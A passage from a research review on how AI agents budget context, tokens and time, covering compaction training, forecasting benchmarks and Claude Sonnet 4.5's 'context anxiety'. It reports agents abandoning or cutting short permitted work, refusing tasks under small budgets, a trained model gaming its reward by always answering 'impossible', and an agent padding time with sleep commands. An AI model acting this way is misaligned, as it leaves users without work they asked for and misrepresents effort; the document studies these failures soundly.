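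Cursor's trained summaries average about 1,000 tokens, while a carefully written prompt thousands of tokens long produced summaries of more than 5,000. When compaction was triggered at 40,000 or 80,000 tokens, it reduced performance half as much with the trained summaries as with the prompted ones. These are the company's own figures on its own benchmark.

One published summary shows what Composer learned to keep. While working to make the video game Doom run on an unusual simulated processor, Composer condensed more than 100,000 tokens of work into about 1,000. The summary lists the simulator's non-standard system-call numbers, the fixes already made, and the place where the program still crashed. Composer solved the task after 170 turns.

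OpenAI has disclosed less. *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) describes the coding model as OpenAI's first "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows" through compaction, and the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) uses the same words. Both establish that compaction was part of training, but neither specifies whether the summaries received their own reward or whether the model had any control over when to compact.

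CompactionRL, which Z.AI used in training its open model GLM-5.2, is much better documented. The harness prompts the agent for a summary when fewer than 10,240 tokens remain, at most three times per attempt. The agent then continues with the summary and its last two turns. It is rewarded only for solving the task. Li and colleagues chose not to grade the summaries separately, since a hand-designed measure might miss the details that matter later.

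Three compactions split an attempt into four stretches of work and three summaries, which all share one final reward. If training treats that reward as coming at the end of each piece, it credits an early summary as if success followed immediately. CompactionRL therefore multiplies the scores in each piece by a factor that gets smaller the more tokens the agent wrote afterwards. It also uses a second network, called a critic, to predict the outcome from each point in the attempt, so tokens in the same attempt can receive different scores.

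Li and colleagues ran the most useful comparison of trained and untrained summaries. All the agents they compared used compaction in the test, and the figures are percentages of tasks solved. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of command-line tasks.

| Training | GLM-4.7-Flash: SWE-bench / Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.5-Air: SWE-bench / Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5 / 13.5 | 59.8 / 21.3 |
| Without compaction | 48.2 / 12.4 | 62.5 / 23.6 |
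| With compaction, summaries left out of the update | 54.5 / 12.4 | 64.5 / 21.7 |
| With compaction, summaries included | 56.0 / 20.2 | 66.4 / 26.2 |

Ordinary training didn't reliably prepare an agent to work from its own summaries. Training with compaction helped on SWE-bench even when the summaries themselves earned no score, so part of the skill is continuing from a summary. Scoring the summaries too gave the best result in every column of the results table, and they grew longer and more detailed during training. When they weren't scored, they became shorter. An outcome reward can therefore teach an agent to use more tokens on a summary because the details are useful later.

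Rewarding good summaries more directly seems to help further. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) trains an agent to behave the same way after a compaction as it would have with its full history. After each compaction, the method compares the probability of every token the agent writes given the summary with its probability given the full history. For example, if reopening a file the agent has already read has a probability of 30% given the summary but only 2% given the full history, that action scores ln(0.02 ÷ 0.30), or about −2.7. The summary is also penalised for the total difference in behaviour that follows it. Training adds these scores, with weights, to the usual score for success.

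With a 4-billion-parameter model and a 32,000-token window, the results were:

| Training | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 45.8% |
| Success only | 58.2% | 46.8% |
| Success and matching behaviour (RECAP) | 62.8% | 51.1% |

The RECAP agent also made fewer tool calls than the success-only agent, though its reward did not penalise them. It made 19.9 calls per search task against 23.4, and 145.6 per coding task against 158.9. Jiang and colleagues suggest that it repeated less of its earlier work.

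Success-only training barely helped on coding here, while it added about six points in CompactionRL. The models differ, but how training assigns the reward to summaries probably matters too. Jiang and colleagues trained their success-only agent with a group-relative method, which gives every summary in an attempt the same score. When Li and colleagues tried a group-relative method on GLM-4.5-Air, it added only two points on SWE-bench and nothing on Terminal-Bench. A final reward can teach an agent to write good summaries, but it does so better when the training method credits the parts of a long attempt that contributed to the result.

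### Agents that can see how much room is left

In BACM-RL, the method in *ContextBudget*, the agent decides before each new search result enters its window whether to leave its history alone, compress parts of it, or compress all of it. At that point it can see how many tokens of context remain and how long the result is, but not the result's contents. With 1,500 tokens free and a 2,200-token result coming, for example, it has to free at least 700 tokens and can choose which parts of its history to compress.

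The reward measures how well the agent's answers match the correct ones, but falls to zero if the context exceeds the budget at any turn. This is the same rule as Gate, applied to context. The budget tightens from 8,000 to 4,000 tokens over the course of training. All the agents below had an 8,000-token window:

| Agent, based on Qwen3-30B | 16 questions | 32 questions | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
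| No context management, untrained | 0.93 | 0.21 | 13.0% |
| Summarises when full, untrained | 2.99 | 2.85 | 13.7% |
| Chooses when to compress, untrained | 0.17 | 0.21 | 8.0% |
| Chooses when to compress, trained (BACM-RL) | 6.26 | 4.55 | 14.7% |

Giving the untrained agent a counter and letting it choose when to summarise lowered its scores on two of the three tests. Training reversed this on the question tasks, though the lead on BrowseComp-Plus is only one point. The agent that summarised at a fixed trigger was not trained, so its lower scores don't show that letting the agent choose is better, and a fair test would train both.

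Wu and colleagues describe an agent that keeps its full history when space is plentiful, compresses selectively as space shrinks, and compresses everything when space is nearly gone. They report that it keeps its advantage as budgets shrink, while most other methods decline. Of these systems, this one comes closest to rationing. However, an agent that always compressed heavily would also perform well on small budgets, and a training schedule that only tightens the budget could encourage that habit.

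Xu and colleagues doubt that agents need training to manage their context. They argue that language models can't reliably tell from the text alone how large each part of it is or how much room is left. Their system, VISTA, displays the size, age and status of every block of context, along with the remaining budget. The agent can move blocks to an archive and read them back later. If the window overflows, VISTA disables the ordinary tools until the agent has made room. On LOCA-Bench, a set of 75 long office-style tasks, Gemini 3 Flash without further training solved 38 with VISTA and 17 with an ordinary harness. The archive accounts for some of that gain, but they report that removing the display lowered performance even when the agent kept its archive.

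VISTA also has an optional training method, which rewards success and penalises a window that is more than 80% full. The penalty rises linearly from 0 at 80% to 1 at 100%. Invalid archive commands are also penalised, as is archiving something only to restore it at once. Apart from the penalty above 80%, Xu and colleagues deliberately gave no reward for archiving or for a smaller context, since an agent could earn it by archiving everything.

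### Fixed triggers and real choices

| System | What sets the moment of compression | Training signal besides the final result |
|---|---|---|
| MemAgent | Harness, after every piece of text | None |
| MEM1 | Harness, every turn | None |
| Composer | Harness, at a set length | None disclosed |
| CompactionRL | Harness, when little room remains | None |
| RECAP | Harness, at a set length | Matching behaviour with the full history |
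| Context-Folding | Agent | Penalties for a long main thread, straying and failed calls |
| BACM-RL | Agent, before each new result | No reward if the context exceeds the budget |
| VISTA with training | Agent, until the window overflows | Penalties for a crowded window and bad archive commands |

In the first five systems, the agents have learned to decide what is worth keeping, which is part of what an agent would need to ration its window, but they don't choose when to compress. CompactionRL's trigger depends on how much room is left, but the harness applies that rule and would do so in the same way with an untrained model.

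Testing an agent at several window sizes doesn't settle whether it has learned to manage its context. Jiang and colleagues tested RECAP with windows from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens, keeping the total token budget at 128,000. Its score on BrowseComp-Plus stayed between 60% and 63% with windows from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens. But the harness adjusted the trigger for summaries to the window size, so the agent only had to cope with more frequent summaries when the window was smaller.

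A better experiment would switch off the trigger and let the agent choose when to compress. Researchers would stop the agent partway through a task, with 20,000 tokens in its context, and change only the stated size of the window, to 24,000, 40,000 or 128,000 tokens. Because the text would be identical in every run, context rot couldn't explain a difference in how often the agent compresses. If it compresses equally often at every stated size, it is following a habit.

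The amount of work left should vary independently of the free space in the window. An agent with 4,000 tokens free has no reason to compress if it only has to write a one-line answer, but it should compress at once if it still has ten files to read. If it compresses in both cases, it is reacting to the low token count rather than comparing the space it has with the space it needs. The training would also have to randomize window sizes.

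The same method could detect a subtler kind of rationing in agents whose harness decides when to compact. CompactionRL and RECAP both allow three compactions per attempt. An agent that knew how many it had left might write a longer summary when more work lay ahead, or hurry to finish after the last one. Researchers could test this by changing the number of compactions left while keeping the history and remaining work the same.

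## Can agents judge what they have left and what they still need?

To choose when to compress its context, an agent has to compare the space it has left with the space it still needs, and it can misjudge either amount. The same is true of turns, money and time. For example, the coding agent might have eight turns left and need five of them to finish the fix.

| Mistake | What the agent believes | Likely result |
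|---|---|---|
| Allowance too low | 4 turns left, 5 needed | It rushes or gives up. |
| Allowance too high | 15 turns left, 5 needed | It explores for six more turns and runs out. |
| Need too low | 8 turns left, 2 needed | It explores for six more turns and runs out. |
| Need too high | 8 turns left, 12 needed | It rushes or gives up. |

When an agent rushes, an observer can't tell whether it has lost count of its turns or overestimated the remaining work. A turn counter would correct the count but wouldn't help the agent estimate the work.

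An agent can misjudge how much of a resource it has left when it has no reliable display. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, underestimates its remaining context. An agent can only forecast how much more it will need, because that depends on what it does next, including mistakes it hasn't made yet. In most tests of budget awareness, the agent is told how much it has left and must estimate how much more it will need.

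### Replaying a run one turn at a time

*BAGEN*, by Lin and colleagues, is the most thorough of these tests. They first let an agent work through a task and record how much each turn uses. They then replay the run to the same model, stopping after every turn except the last. At each stop, they give it the history so far, the amount used on each turn and the total budget. The model predicts how much more it will use, either as a range, such as 8,000 to 12,000 tokens, or as "impossible" if it predicts that the task can no longer succeed within the budget. They ask for the estimates in a replay because estimating also uses tokens, which would distort the original run.

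If the run goes on to succeed, a range that contains the actual need earns

score = 1 − (upper end − lower end) ÷ actual need

with a minimum of 0. A range that misses the actual need earns nothing, and neither does "impossible". If the agent will actually use another 10,000 tokens, for example:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| 9,500 to 10,500 | 0.9 |
| 8,000 to 12,000 | 0.6 |
| 5,000 to 15,000 | 0 (too wide) |
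| 6,000 to 9,500 | 0 (misses) |
| Impossible | 0 |

The model must give a range that is as tight as possible but still contains the true figure. The prompt sets no confidence level, so there is no hit rate that a well-calibrated model should reach. Some models may miss more often simply because they give narrower ranges.

Lin and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B, all with reasoning switched off or set low. The tasks were Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets; Search-R1, a set of questions that take several searches; GitHub issues from SWE-bench; and the simulated warehouse. The warehouse has no natural pass mark, so Lin and colleagues chose cash targets and budgets that half of the recorded runs met.

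These are the results on SWE-bench:

| Model | Issues solved | Feasibility score | Ranges that contain the actual need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.9% | 51.1% | 30.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.8% | 37.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.8% | 58.2% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 57.8% | 40.2% | 44.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 33.3% | 35.1% | 6.5% |

The feasibility score measures how well a model distinguishes runs that will succeed within budget from runs that won't, weighting both kinds equally. A model that gives the same answer every time scores 33.3% if half the runs succeed. Both Claude models scored exactly 33.3% after the first turn in the warehouse, so they may not have been distinguishing between runs at that stage. Over all turns, they scored 63% and 65%.

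Each column of the table has a different leader, and Lin and colleagues conclude that doing a task well and estimating the resources it needs are separate abilities. They also cite a weak correlation of about 0.35, but they give this figure for three different pairs of measures: task success and range hit rate, task success and feasibility score, and range hit rate and feasibility score.

The published results allow a rough check. Across all 20 combinations of model and environment, range hit rate and feasibility score correlate at about 0.33. Task success correlates at about 0.45 with feasibility score and 0.44 with range hit rate, but only across 15 combinations, because the warehouse environment has no success rate. The figure of 0.35 is therefore closest to the correlation between range hit rate and feasibility score. With only 15 points, a correlation of 0.45 is compatible with anything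 from no relationship to a strong one (the 95% interval runs from −0.08 to 0.78). The different rankings are better evidence that the abilities are separate, though they are not conclusive either.

### Optimistic until the money is nearly gone

The direction of the errors is much clearer, with the models' ranges too low more often than too high in all 20 combinations. Weaker models were more optimistic than stronger ones, and the two Claude models came closest to an even balance. An agent with this bias can track its remaining budget exactly and still use it too quickly, because it underestimates how much more the task will take.

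The bias lasted longest on runs that ended in failure, where it did the most harm. On those runs, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and they mostly switched to predicting failure in the last fifth of the run. Their estimates changed before then, but did not always improve. Gemini's feasibility score on Sokoban was 40.0% after the first turn and 61.9% over all turns, while Qwen's score on SWE-bench fell from 47.6% to 35.1%.

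In the warehouse, the agent knows the number of turns in advance, so its predictions can be compared with a simple method that assumes the average use per turn will stay the same. If the agent has spent $120,000 in the first 4 of 12 turns, or $30,000 per turn, this method predicts that it will spend another $240,000 in the remaining 8. The models usually beat this method when predicting storage use, so they evidently use some knowledge of the task, but they often failed to beat it when predicting cost.

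Late warnings can still save tokens. Lin and colleagues calculated that if the harness had stopped each run at the first answer of "impossible", it would have saved 28% of the tokens spent on failed runs with Opus and 64% with GPT-5.2, with the other models in between. It would also have stopped some runs that went on to succeed, lowering success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

These averages depend heavily on the warehouse, where the savings ranged from 42% to 91% and nearly all the mistaken stops occurred. On SWE-bench, the savings ranged from 7% with Qwen to 51% with Gemini, and no model gave up on a successful run. On Search-R1, three of the five models saved nothing because most runs were too short for an early warning to help. The calculation also leaves out the tokens needed to ask for an estimate on every turn.

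### Can training improve the estimates?

Lin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make these estimates on an easier version of Sokoban. Half the test positions could still lead to success within the budget. The untrained model judged 25.5% of the positions correctly, which is worse than guessing. After supervised training on 794 examples with correct answers, it judged about 90% correctly.

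They take this as a sign that the model already had the ability and only needed to learn how to express it. But the model may have learned from the examples which Sokoban positions tend to be hopeless. Its ranges improved much less than its yes-or-no judgements. After supervised training and then reinforcement learning, 47% of its ranges contained the actual need, up from 10.5%. Training on examples with wider ranges raised this figure to around 90% or higher, but those ranges were up to 2,000 tokens wide in a puzzle with a budget of 2,500.

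Reinforcement learning without the supervised examples failed completely because of how it rewarded answers. A correct "impossible" earned 0.2, while a tight range containing the actual need could earn up to 1.8. Half the positions were impossible, so always answering "impossible" would earn an average of 0.1. The untrained model earned only about 0.02 on average because its ranges rarely contained the actual need. Training therefore pushed it towards answering "impossible" every time, and it stopped producing the ranges that could have earned it more.

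Trained estimators also did poorly on new tasks. Lin and colleagues moved models between Sokoban and Search-R1 in three experiments, and the models kept only 17% to 36% of the reward they had earned on their original task. In two of the three experiments, none of the predicted ranges contained the actual need. This transfer was much weaker than what Lamb and colleagues found in agents trained to act within a budget. An agent can learn a habit that saves resources, such as packing several calls into one step, without being able to forecast how much it will use, and the habit may be useful on more tasks than the forecasting.

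### Forecasting the cost before starting

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, tested whether coding agents can estimate their token use before they start work, when an estimate is most useful to the person paying. They ran eight models four times each on the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Separately, they asked each model to look through the code and predict how many tokens it would use, without attempting the fix.

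The highest correlation between predicted and actual token use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens. All eight models tended to underestimate their use. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as much on the prediction as on the task itself, while GPT-5.2 used less than 6% as much and predicted moderately well.

Part of the error is unavoidable, and even an ideal forecaster would have to give a range, because the same agent can use very different numbers of tokens on the same issue. On average, the most expensive of four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases it used up to 30 times as many tokens.

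A small error in predicting the number of turns can become a larger error in predicting input tokens. The harness sends the whole conversation back to the model on every turn, and Bai and colleagues count all of it as input, whereas *BAGEN* counts only new text. If every turn adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads 420,000 tokens over 20 turns but 1.64 million over 40. An agent that expects to take half as many turns as it does therefore underestimates its input about fourfold. This probably helps explain why most models predicted input less accurately than output.

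Bai and colleagues also compared 230 issues that every model solved with 100 that none did. All the models generally used more tokens on the unsolved issues, but GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than half a million extra per issue, while Kimi K2 used about two million. Bai and colleagues suggest that the models can't reliably detect when a task is beyond them. Some of the extra use is justified because harder issues deserve more effort. But in the runs that used the most tokens, agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files, and the extra tokens did little to improve accuracy.

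### Telling the time without a clock

Time is harder to track than turns or tokens, because a language model has no internal clock and can't detect how fast it is running. Garikaparthi (2026) points out in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* that 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds to generate on one machine and 20 on another.

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested how much agents rely on outside cues, such as timestamps in a test log, to judge how long their own finished runs had taken. The agents were Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex. With the full session available, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of only 1.07. Without the timestamps and other cues, the factor rose to 5.4 for Sol and about 2.6 for the other two. Much of this error came from short quiz questions, and excluding them brought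 the factors down to between 1.4 and 2.0. The stripped transcripts also lacked some of the models' reasoning, which may have added to the error.

An agent that can read a clock can know almost exactly how much time it has left, but it has to check the clock and act on what it finds. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested 18 models on conversations in which time passes between messages. The models often failed to account for this time when deciding whether to call a tool. They relied on old information that might have changed, or looked up information again when what they had was still fresh. A coding agent with this problem might trust yesterday's test results after other people had changed the code.

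Forecasts of time go wrong in the opposite direction from forecasts of tokens. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked the same three agents how long each of 222 tasks would take, then timed them in separate runs without a limit:

| Agent | Forecasts that were too high | Median forecast | Median actual time | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 15 min | 6 min | 3.8× |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 15 min | 10 min | 2.9× |
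| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63% | 15 min | 13 min | 2.6× |

The agents could roughly distinguish longer tasks from shorter ones, since their forecasts rose roughly in proportion to the actual times. Their main error was that the forecasts were too high overall.

Older models also overestimated how long tasks would take. Garikaparthi gave 68 short tasks to GPT-5 and GPT-4o, and their median estimates were 6.1 and 3.6 times the actual duration. In the study by Bai and colleagues, however, GPT-5 and other models underestimated their token use. The two studies used very different tasks, but because GPT-5 overestimated time, underestimating tokens doesn't seem to come from a general tendency to think that work will be easy.

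A likely reason is that models learn about durations from what people have written about human work. Garikaparthi found that models predicted minutes for tasks they finished in seconds. In an early trial for *AgentTime*, Claude Fable 5 estimated that a skilled professional would need about four times as long as it would. Its estimates evidently allowed for working faster than a person, but the forecasts in the table are consistent with a model that doesn't allow for this enough. Token use has no human equivalent. An agent with these biases could drop useful work because it overestimates the time it needs, or take on too much because it underestimates the tokens it needs.

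### Pacing work to a deadline

The newest evidence on how agents use their time comes from *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft or training a small language model to play chess, with limits of 4 to 18 hours. The tasks have no pass mark, so an agent can nearly always do more. Cole and colleagues ran six models with limits ranging from 1/128 of the normal time to all of it.

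GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol worked nearly to the time limit in every case. Claude Fable 5.2 stopped after 82% to 88% of the time allowed and Claude Opus 5.5 after 60% to 75%, whether the limit was minutes or hours. All four models adjusted their work to the limit over a 128-fold range. But Cole and colleagues observe that the Claude models seemed to plan around the limit rather than the needs of the task, since they stopped at about the same fraction of the time whether or not more work would have helped.

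Leaving time unused lowered scores when time was short. With an eighth of the normal limit or less, Astra scored 5 to 7 points above Fable 5.2. With the full limit, Fable 5.2 led by 10 points, although it still stopped early.

A further experiment changed only Opus 5.5's time limit. On aircraft design, Opus scored 14.3 points higher with a limit of eight hours than with four, even though 38 of its 48 runs under the eight-hour limit finished within four hours. The other ten runs would have had to score about 69 points higher on average to produce the whole gain, so the limit must have changed how Opus worked in the shorter runs too. With the four-hour limit, Opus often stopped after about one hour, and no run in the experiment reached its limit.

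Opus was responding to its allowance, but it was also saving time that it could have used to do better work. It may have overestimated how long a more ambitious design would take, as the agents in *AgentTime* overestimated their own running times. Cole and colleagues did not ask for such forecasts, so this is a guess. The effect isn't universal. On the same task, GLM-5.3 worked for as long and scored as well with an eight-hour limit as with a sixteen-hour one.

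An agent may also stop too soon because it overrates its work and so underestimates how much is left to do. Cole and colleagues grade agents on hidden test cases. When asked to predict their grades, all fourteen models on the leaderboard guessed too high, by 21 points on average.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko instead told agents to work on a task for a set period, from about a minute to 60 hours, but didn't force them to stop when it ended. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, Sol in 39% and Fable 5.1 in 4%. When the requested time for the same task was 16 times longer, Astra worked about 12 times longer, Sol 5 times and Fable 1.9 times. Changing the harness made much less difference than changing the model.

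Fable 5.1's weak response seems to conflict with the way Fable 5.2 followed its limits in *OWE-Bench*. The type of task explains at least part of the difference. Fable 5.1's results imply that, when asked to work 16 times as long, it would work about 8.5 times as long on open-ended tasks, such as building a program or optimising a solution, and about 1.6 times as long on other tasks. It appears to stop when it considers a task complete, and an open-ended task gives it less reason to stop.

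An agent can also finish on time without using the time well. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko classified 49 of Astra's on-time runs on agent tasks by what happened near the end. In 11 Astra was still working, in 24 it was rechecking earlier work, and in 14 it appeared to have finished and then ran a sleep command until the time was up. Astra was following its instructions, but using up spare time by sleeping isn't rationing. For all three agents, the longest requested time gave the same score as the shortest on nearly two thirds of tasks.

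Agents working on machine-learning projects have also left much of a generous time limit unused. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) varied the limit for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.2. The average result of a single attempt improved with a longer limit. But agents prompted to use as much of 12 hours as possible still used far less on average. Choosing the best of several attempts brought little further improvement once the limit for each reached about three hours.

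### Training in a world that doesn't wait

In most training environments, nothing changes while the model thinks, so it misses nothing by thinking longer. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) instead trained Qwen3-4B to play two simple video games, Frogger and Snake, that move on each time the model has written a certain number of tokens. If the model hasn't chosen a move by then, the game continues without one. The method adds no separate penalty for tokens, so the only downside of thinking for too long is what may happen in the game, such as a car hitting the frog.

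The table gives the reward earned in Snake as the game gets faster. Each row adds a change to the training in the row above.

| Training | 200 tokens per game step | 100 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Game moves on while the model thinks | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Model also sees each change as it happens | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Speed also increases gradually during training | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

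The model trained in a game that waited for it learned to play Snake, but it reasoned for too long once the game stopped waiting. Training under real time pressure fixed much of this problem. Showing the model each change helped most at the slowest speed, where it had time to use the information, and starting training with a slow game helped most at the higher speeds. On a Snake task not used in training, the model trained with the full method scored 0.89, 0.73 and 0.60 at the three speeds, compared with 0.17, 0.02 and 0.01 for the model trained in the game that waited.

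This is good evidence that an agent can learn to limit its thinking by experiencing the consequences of being late. It is weaker evidence that one agent can judge how much time it has. Training appears to end at the same speed used in the test, so the agent may have learned only how long to think at that speed, just as an agent trained with a fixed turn limit may have learned only that limit. Testing a single trained agent at several unannounced speeds would show whether it adjusts.

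Earlier work tried to solve the problem with a better harness. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) found that strong models struggled in such games whether they responded quickly or planned at length. It proposed AgileThinker, in which one process keeps reasoning while another uses the unfinished reasoning to choose moves. In the tests by Schneider and colleagues, AgileThinker held up better at high speed than the model trained without time pressure, but fell well short of the models trained with it.

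*Timely Machine* (2026) reports a similar difference for agents with time budgets for reasoning and tool use. A model already trained on supervised examples finished on time notably more often after reinforcement learning with time limits. Reinforcement learning without time limits, starting from the same model, did not produce comparable strategies. But according to Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, *Timely Machine* also rewards models for using their whole budget, so its agents had a direct incentive to watch the time as well as to get the answer right.

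## What does "context anxiety" show?

In most of the studies so far, researchers set a budget and measured how agents handled it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 conserved its context in ordinary commercial use without being asked. In September 2025 Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, reported that the model hurried to finish its work as its context window filled, sometimes with plenty of room left. Cognition called this "context anxiety", a term that describes the model's behavior and doesn't imply that it feels anything.

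### Finishing early with room to spare

Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that Sonnet 4.5 was the first model the company had seen respond to how full its context window was. As the model neared what it believed was the limit, it summarised its progress and settled on fixes more quickly. Sometimes it took shortcuts or left the task unfinished.

It also readily ran several commands or read several files at once early in a session, but became more cautious about this as the window filled. This is a sensible way to ration context, because an agent that opens four files of 10,000 tokens each at once has used 40,000 tokens before it can find out that the first file was enough.

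The model's notes are harder to explain as an attempt to conserve context. Without any prompting, Sonnet 4.5 wrote summaries of its work to files, and it did this more often near the end of its context window. Writing summaries uses context too, and in some cases the agent used more tokens on them than on the problem itself. The notes help only if the agent later loses the text they summarise, so the model seemed to be preparing to lose its context rather than trying to conserve it. But the notes sometimes left out important details of the task, and Devin performed worse when Cognition relied on them instead of its own memory system.

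Cognition also found that Sonnet 4.5 consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, while giving very precise figures. An agent that has 60,000 tokens left but estimates 20,000 has good reason to wrap up, so the decision to stop may have been sound given the wrong estimate. The models in *BAGEN* instead underestimated how much more they needed, which would make an agent work for too long.

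Instructions at the start of the conversation didn't stop the early finishes, so Cognition repeated them at the end of the prompt. Cognition also switched on a trial version of the model with a window of a million tokens, but never used more than 200,000 of them. With that change, the model worked normally, without the shortcuts.

Cognition gives no figures for how often Sonnet 4.5 stopped early or how much the larger window helped. It considered the model a big improvement overall, and the rebuilt Devin ran twice as fast and scored 12% higher on the company's own tests. The early finishes were therefore a flaw in an agent that was getting better at long tasks.

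### A running count in the context

Sonnet 4.5 is told how full its context window is. Anthropic's servers add a line giving the window's size to the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. After every tool call, they add a message such as "35,000 of 200,000 tokens used, 165,000 remaining". Anthropic calls this feature context awareness, and it is always on.

The stated total depends on the size of the context window. The October 2025 version of Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* lists it as 200,000 tokens by default, 500,000 for business users of the Claude app, and a million for developers in the large-window trial. This probably explains why Cognition's change worked. With 150,000 tokens in use, the model would normally read that it had 50,000 left, but with the million-token window it would read that it had 850,000 left, and still 800,000 when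 it reached Cognition's cap.

Cognition therefore came close to running the cleanest test of rationing, which is to change only the stated budget. But it doesn't report running the same tasks under both settings, and Anthropic may have changed other things about how it served the large-window version.

Sonnet 4.5's wrong figures are puzzling, because it could have copied the running count from the latest message and been almost exactly right. It may have calculated its own figure, or subtracted the tokens it still expected to use. Cognition doesn't explain the errors.

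Anthropic has changed its account of which models receive the messages and what the messages are for. In December 2025, its release guide *What's new in Claude 4.5* listed six models, while earlier and later documentation lists only two.

| Date | Models with context awareness | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | To persist until the end of the task, which Claude is "natively trained" to do |
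| December 2025 | Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5, Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5 | To help prevent the model from abandoning tasks too early |
| November 2026 | Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 only | To manage long tasks according to the space that remains (no mention of training) |

Anthropic presented the feature as a remedy for giving up too early, while Cognition saw the model wrap up too early even with the feature. Both accounts could be right. Without a count, a model might stop at 60,000 tokens because it overestimates how full its window is, and the messages would correct that. At 150,000 tokens, the same messages might make it rush. To find out whether the feature reduces early stopping overall, researchers would have to run Sonnet 4.5 with and without it on the same tasks.

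### The behaviour fades in Opus 4.5

An engineer at Anthropic describes running into the problem too, while building a harness for coding sessions that last several hours. Compaction wasn't enough to keep Sonnet 4.5 working well on long tasks, so the harness cleared the context window completely and started a new agent with a structured handover of the state of the work and the next steps. These context resets solved the problem, but they made the harness more complicated and added tokens and delay to every run.

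Compaction summarises the conversation, which leaves fewer tokens in the window, so the next usage message should show more room. A model that responded only to that number would then stop hurrying. The engineer's explanation for why compaction fell short is that it doesn't give the agent a clean slate. For example, a summary might carry over the agent's own remark that it was running out of space and had to finish quickly.

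According to the engineer, Opus 4.5 "largely removed" the behaviour, and the next harness ran each build as one continuous session with compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, written by three of the engineer's colleagues, makes the stronger claim that with Opus 4.5 the behaviour was "gone" and the resets had become "dead weight". Neither account gives a rate of early stopping for either model.

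A larger window can't be the reason, because Opus 4.5 had the standard 200,000 tokens. A missing count could be. If the November 2026 list also describes how Opus 4.5 worked at its release, the model received no usage messages and had nothing to react to. If the December 2025 list is right, it did receive them, and the change must lie in how the model responds. (The October 2025 list can't settle this, since it predates Opus 4.5.)

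The December list also includes Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, which came out before Sonnet 4.5. Cognition had not noticed this behaviour in earlier models. If Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 were already receiving the messages then, the messages alone don't make a model stop early.

### Countdowns that developers choose

Newer Claude models get a countdown only when a developer sets a task budget. Task budgets work with Opus 4.7 and nearly all later models. The developer chooses a number of tokens to cover everything the agent does in response to one request, including its reasoning, tool calls and the results it reads. Anthropic's servers then insert a countdown into the conversation.

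In Anthropic's worked example, a developer allows 100,000 tokens for a security check of a code repository. Claude writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and a first command, which leaves 95,000. The command returns 2,800 tokens of output and Claude writes another 4,000, which leaves 88,200. After 1,200 more tokens of output and a 6,000-token report, 81,000 remain.

Summarising a conversation frees context space but doesn't restore any of the task budget. Even if the servers compact the conversation midway, the tokens Claude has already used still count. Claude reasons less as the budget runs down.

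Anthropic warned in June 2026 that a token budget that is clearly too small can make Claude refuse a task, cut its scope sharply or stop early with a partial result. Its example was a budget of 20,000 tokens, the smallest it accepts, for a coding job that takes hours. It advised developers who see unexpected refusals to raise the budget before looking for other causes. It also recommends that they first measure how many tokens their tasks use without a budget and start from the 99th percentile, which would be too little for only about one task in a hundred.

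Task budgets are only advisory. If the limit were hard, refusing the coding job would make sense, because an agent that started would run out of tokens long before it had anything useful. Still, the refusal suggests that Claude compares its budget with what the job needs, at least roughly, because it has to judge that the job takes far more than 20,000 tokens. Anthropic gives no refusal rates, so it's unclear how well Claude makes this comparison when the budget is only slightly too small.

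Newer models still stop well short of some limits, as Opus 5.5 did with its time limits in tests by Cole and colleagues. Sonnet 4.5 may have been an extreme case of a more common tendency.

Outside researchers could use task budgets to study this with an experiment like the one proposed earlier for context windows. They would resend one half-finished transcript with several different budgets and count how often Claude stops at each.

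### Giving up because an answer looks too long

Some models give up on long tasks without any running count. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver moves a stack of disks to another peg, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to write out every move. Language models then searched the tested models' reasoning for statements that the answer would be too long to write out. The paper attributes a failure to context anxiety when a model abandons the puzzle with such a claim, and to lack of ability when it tries and gets the answer wrong.

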